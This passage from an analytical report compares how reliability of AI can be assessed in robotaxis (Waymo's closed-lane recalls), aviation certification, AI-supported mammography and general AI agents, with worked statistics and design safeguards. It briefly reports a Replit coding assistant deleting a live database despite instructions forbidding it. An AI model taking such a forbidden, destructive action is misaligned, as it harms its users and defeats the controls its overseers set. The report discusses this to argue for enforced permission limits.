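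The rule also assumes that encounters are independent, but Waymo's failures came in clusters. The two recall filings describe 24 incidents, and 18 of them happened on just four days if the eight in autumn include the three cars near Burlingame. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones in the same light will tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of encounters:

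*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of encounters, *m* is the number of cars that pass each closure, and ρ is the correlation between the results of cars at the same closure. ρ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all the cars at a closure do the same thing. The table applies the formula to 30,000 clean encounters at 300 closures, each passed by 100 cars.

| Correlation ρ | Effective encounters | Failure rate is below |
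|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | about 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.5 | about 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The formula is only approximate for a record with no failures, and nobody knows ρ in advance. The cautious approach is to count closures instead of cars, so 30,000 clean encounters require 30,000 different closures. Few fleets could encounter that many soon after a fix, so most of the test would have to run in simulation, with varied cones, lighting, traffic and police vehicles. The 2,201 road-works scenes that Ghosh and colleagues built would be a useful start, but passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 730, and the result would apply only to the planner.

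Some of the test closures should also come from cities that supplied no data for the fix. Otherwise the network may have learned only the particular closures that caused trouble, rather than closures in general. For example, Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events included better information about planned closures. That helps a car avoid a ramp that a road agency has listed, but not necessarily a gap between cones in the next lane. Each sensor set also needs its own test, because the autumn incidents involved both generations of Waymo's system, according to Wilkins.

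### Releasing an update in stages

Before an update carries passengers, careful developers run regression tests, which repeat scenes that earlier versions handled and failures that engineers believe they have fixed. The total score can improve even when an update introduces new failures. If the old version passed 9,980 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,990, the update may have fixed 18 failures and introduced eight new ones. Engineers have to examine those eight scenes as well as the total, because even one may be serious, such as a scene with a school bus.

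In a staged rollout, a few cars then run the new version before the rest of the fleet. This catches frequent faults but can easily miss rare ones. Waymo released the version with the school-bus fault about three and a half weeks before deploying it widely. If 5% of the fleet (an invented share) had run it during that time, those cars would have driven about 350,000 miles. At the later rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 25%, compared with about 81% in the first week of full deployment.

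Near misses, such as hard braking close to cones, happen much more often than entries into closed lanes, so monitoring them can give developers earlier warning. But a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't record a near miss there. Developers therefore need a second source, such as road agencies' lists of closures, which they can compare with the routes their cars took.

It also helps to decide before release how many failures will trigger a withdrawal. Suppose the company would tolerate an average of one closed-lane episode every two months. If episodes are independent, the chance of three or more in a month is about 1.4%, so three in a month would be a sensible trigger. Waymo's cars probably had four or five incidents in the five weeks before Burlingame, but the first new restriction in published accounts of the filing came on 6 November. After a recall, a stricter trigger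 makes sense, and a single repeat could send the cars back to testing with safety drivers.

A partial withdrawal works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. NHTSA (2026) lists weather and map limits as the interim remedy for the April flood, but Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets in May. The freeway change of 6 November failed sooner. A full withdrawal from freeways doesn't require the company to predict where road crews will place cones.

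### What crash reports leave out

When a new version reaches the road, outsiders depend heavily on the crash reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires. The resulting federal crash count leaves out traffic violations that don't involve a collision. Waymo says the 11 autumn incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so the fleet could have driven into closed lanes every week without adding to that count. Passing a stopped school bus without a collision wouldn't add to it either.

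City workers record some of these events. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* recounts a Fast Company review of hundreds of pages of government records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. San Francisco bus drivers had logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. The city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month, including blocked traffic, cars in cycle lanes and two collisions with dogs. Austin police described cars that crossed double lines, failed to recognise funeral processions and drove into areas officers had closed. Cummings estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

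These logs show what kinds of failure happen but not how often per mile. People may also be quicker to report an empty driverless car in a cycle lane than a delivery van.

Recall filings fill part of the gap, since a company can report a defect before anybody crashes. But the company must first conclude that there is a defect. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the June recall 58 days after the first Phoenix event, and NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June, four days later. In the meantime, the seven cars had driven into the Bay Area road works. A crash doesn't guarantee a quick recall either, because somebody still has to work out why it happened. The recall over officers' signals came about six months after the collision that prompted it.

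A better rule would require companies to report a short list of dangerous violations, along with how many times their cars had the opportunity to commit them. For closed lanes, companies would report how many closures their cars encountered and how many times the cars entered a closed lane. The company that searches its recordings most thoroughly could look the worst because it would find the most violations. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing vehicle locations with road agencies' closure records, instead of relying on each company to notice its own mistakes.

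### Fast correction and repeated failure

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it grows, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There is a good argument for that view. The company updated 3,871 cars in two weeks in June. In November it took all 4,488 off the freeways, with the last restrictions in place by 11 November, Tiền Phong reports. As with the school-bus update, no campaign aimed at human drivers could have worked as fast. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

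Waymo also described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. This is hard to accept after 24 incidents in seven months, across two states and two generations of hardware. California's regulator, the DMV, told CBS News that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

The June update may have helped even though the incidents recurred. If it cut the failure rate per closure by 80%, but the cars then met five times as many closures, the number of incidents would stay the same. Without a count of closures, outsiders can't tell whether this happened. The incidents may also have had different causes, since a ramp sign, a gap between cones and a moving line of police cars are different things to recognise. But if so, Waymo had fixed how its cars handled some types of closure and returned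 to freeways before it knew how they would handle the others. Either way, the company had too little evidence in June that the problem was solved.

Waymo has shown that it can stop a known failure quickly by withdrawing the service, but not that it can repair this one quickly.

Koopman welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. He also pointed out that airports account for much of the value Waymo could gain and are awkward to reach without freeways. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to return, which makes it more important to agree on the test beforehand. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without exposing the public to an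 unsupervised car. The results would be most convincing if Waymo reported them per closure, separately for each generation of hardware, and counted every time the specialist had to keep the car out.

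## Whether a result for driving carries over to other critical uses

California's regulator can ask Waymo how many lane closures its cars met and how many they entered. For many other critical uses of AI, nobody could yet set such a definite test. Waymo's record shows that software with learned parts can match people in at least one dangerous job. But it gives no failure rate for a different network doing a different job, so each new use needs its own evidence, which is easier to get in some fields than in others.

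### What makes driving comparatively easy to assess

Driving has five features that make reliability easier to achieve and check. Cars meet ordinary hazards all the time, so the operator of a large fleet can tell within weeks if injury crashes have become much more frequent. Human drivers do the same work on the same streets, and their recorded crashes provide a benchmark. An operator can limit its cars to chosen streets, speeds and weather. When the software can't handle a situation, the car can usually come to a safe stop within seconds. And companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so they can't pick which ones to disclose.

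Even driving has these features only imperfectly. Deaths are too rare to count quickly, stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous, and a car can enter a closed lane without causing a reportable event. But if another use lacks one of the features altogether, something else has to make up for it.

### What aviation regulators accept

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, has built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins took the network to the FAA. The company submitted the network's design and intended operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules.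 Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the developer's own account, and agreeing on evidence is not the same as having a product in service.

Collins chose the altitude adviser because a mistake by it does little harm. Aircraft engineers give each function an assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, where the one-in-a-billion limit applies, and level D is for minor ones. The altitude adviser is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow it.

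According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, engineers can't count on listing every way a trained network might fail. The agency therefore suggests heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft. For the same reason, it wants experience with minor functions before it moves to more critical ones.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency treats learning AI as a research topic. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on data from real flights, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. This makes correcting a whole fleet slower than it is for Waymo, but lowers the chance that an update introduces a fault.

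The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is instead writing general guidance before approving applications. EASA (2026) sorts AI into three levels by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists people, level 2 AI cooperates with them under human oversight, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's initial policy covers levels 1 and 2, accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and excludes any component at assurance level A or B. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance for consultation that also addresses reinforcement learning and level 3, but the draft is not an approval of any system.

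Under that policy, EASA would not accept a network whose errors could kill even a few people, and errors by the network in a driverless taxi could do that. But aviation regulators have a very good safety record with conventional systems to protect, and they can't release a system, count its crashes and improve it when one crash may kill hundreds, so their policy doesn't show that the taxis are unsafe.

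Some people in the industry think regulators worry too much about whether a feature uses a neural network. One interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify any feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. That works well when they can test most of the behaviour. If an altitude adviser had five inputs and testers tried 20 values of each, a computer could run all 3.2 million combinations. But even a tiny camera image has more possible versions than anyone could ever run. The argument is therefore strong for the Collins function but weak for a network that looks for a runway.

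A joint standard from European and American engineering bodies may settle what evidence both regulators accept. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025, its first edition was due in mid-2026 and covered only levels C and D, because the working group couldn't agree on anything for A and B. The FAA worried that the draft dealt too much with the development process and too little with the finished network. It wants figures for the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the range of valid inputs.

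Approvals have been slow. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approval by the end of 2025, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warnings as a likely candidate. EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 lists proposed rules, guidance and research, but no approved function. The same month, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation.

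Research has gone further than policy. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) considers a learned system at the highest assurance level, though it carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy. ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance standard, is an earlier exception of a sort. The FAA counts it as an existing use of AI because its designers used machine learning to develop the risk models that replaced hand-designed scenarios.

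An aircraft can't pull over, so it has to land to stop safely. AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* describes Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which provides this fallback on a small business jet. If the pilot can't fly, the system selects an airport and runway, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops. Regulators have certified it, but the process is far more complicated than stopping a car at the kerb, and the aircraft has to stay controllable throughout the landing.

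### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medicine can provide randomised comparisons, which driving lacks. Nobody randomly assigns passengers to a robotaxi or a human driver, so Waymo has to build its human benchmark from police records, with corrections. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to two kinds of breast screening, so any initial differences between the groups were due to chance.

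Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis included 105,915 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

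The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

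The headline figure of 12% fewer interval cancers comes from the first row, but chance could easily explain it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is narrowly within that margin.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the two years. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to harm the woman, though this is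 less of a concern because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive ones. The trial didn't measure deaths.

This trial of AI-supported mammography is still better evidence, in some ways, than anything available for robotaxis. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government paid for it, and its comparison group avoids most arguments about benchmarks. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to earlier results reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

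The mammography result is for radiologists working with the software. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. It also applies to only one product, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) identifies as Transpara 1.7.0. The main result came out three years after the last woman enrolled, and a supplier can release many versions in that time.

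### Whether AI agents do the same thing twice

General AI agents have no standard task comparable to reading a mammogram or driving across Phoenix, since the same agent may edit code and issue refunds. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, has developed one common measure, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR also estimates the length for an 80% success rate, which is shorter.

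The size of the gap depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. A hypothetical agent might have *h* = 10 hours and *b* = 0.6.

| Success rate | Longest task |
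|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

An agent that succeeds at day-long jobs half the time may therefore be dependable only for very short ones. The bottom two rows extrapolate the curve well beyond what such tests can check, because if even 1% of a test's tasks have wrong answer keys, a perfect agent scores only 99%.

If *h* doubles and the curve keeps its shape, the length in every row doubles, so agents become more reliable at any given task as they become more capable. The 50% length is still five times the 80% length.

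Rabanser and colleagues, who found reliability lagging behind capability (see section 1), measured reliability differently. They used 165 web-browsing and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

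The agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, however, they were no better than older models at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse.

Part of the disagreement arises because the measures count different things. Suppose an agent always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100, and its successor always fails the same 10. The successor fails a third as often, but both have a perfect consistency score. People who care only about the number of failures can reasonably say that agents have become more reliable, but there has been much less progress for those who need to know which runs will fail.

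With only five runs per task, the measurements are also imprecise. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will have an average consistency score of 0.2, although its true consistency is zero. If an agent succeeds in all five runs, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 55%. Neither benchmark could reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, which matters most if that failure is severe. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one kind of supporting software around the model for each benchmark, and relied on another language model to judge whether agents had broken safety rules.

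More runs would fix some of this, but they wouldn't provide a stable system to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies build applications on a language model owned by someone else, who may update it without notice. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and many tasks have no agreed right answer to score against. By contrast, Waymo's engineers know when their software has changed and whether the car hit something.

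### Trusting the AI with less

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by designing the system so that fewer of the AI's mistakes cause harm, though each such design has a drawback.

**A simple monitor** is a short piece of conventional software that checks the AI's output and blocks it if it breaks a fixed rule. For the altitude adviser, it could reject any altitude above the aircraft's certified maximum. Engineers can verify the code for such a rule line by line. If a learned function gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, a dangerous output gets through once in 10 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing the learned function's rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours of testing, while showing the combined rate by testing alone would take 30 million.

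The two failure rates can be multiplied only if the system and its monitor fail independently. If one dangerous output in ten comes from a bad sensor reading that also makes the monitor fail, the combined rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours. A rule that depends on recognising people also needs a learned system, as Waymo's check on its cars' paths does. Monitors can also raise false alarms. If one triggers a needless emergency landing once in 1,000 hours, a fleet flying a million hours a year will make 1,000 needless landings a year.

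Having a human make the decision protects people if that human can notice the AI's mistake in time and knows enough to correct it. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because people may trust the system too much or too little. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

That kind of checking takes nearly as much labour as doing the work. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software could have saved at most half of the readings. Sending only the doubtful cases to a second person takes less labour, but the AI must then identify them. The mammography software sorted cases well enough for the trial to succeed. Current agents are much less suited to this, given how poorly they identified their own failures on GAIA.

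Limiting what an AI agent can do reduces the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. A company might let an agent read a database but not delete anything, or issue refunds only up to £50. The software that carries out the action has to enforce the limit. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Withholding permission to delete the database would have prevented this, whatever the model tried to do.

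A cap on each refund doesn't cap the total. If a fault makes the agent issue 10,000 wrong refunds of £50, the company loses £500,000, so it also needs a daily limit on total refunds. These limits reduce what the agent can do. Customers who are owed £60 have to wait for a person, and if the limits are tight, the company needs nearly as many people as before.

### The three uses compared

Breast screening meets most of the conditions that make driving assessable, and it also has a randomised comparison. A narrow cockpit adviser meets some of them, but a learned function that could bring down an aircraft has neither failures that can be counted nor an easy way to stop. General agents meet the fewest, although an owner can improve this considerably by restricting an agent to a single task with reversible actions.

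| Condition | Aviation | Breast screening | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent exposure | partly: many flights, but catastrophes are too rare to count | yes: 105,915 women in one trial | yes, but with few published failure counts from real use |
| Measured human benchmark | partly: accident records, which seldom isolate one function | yes: a randomised control group | mostly missing: human task times, but rarely human error rates |
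| Bounded domain | yes for a narrow adviser | yes: screening mammograms | only if the owner restricts tasks and tools |
| Safe stop | seldom: the aircraft still has to land | yes: another radiologist can read the image | only before an irreversible action |
| Compulsory reporting | yes for accidents | partly: the trial needed two years of follow-up to find missed cancers | no general scheme for everyday failures |
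| Best evidence described here | an agreed method for certifying a level D function | a randomised trial of one product version, used with radiologists | benchmark results from five runs per task |
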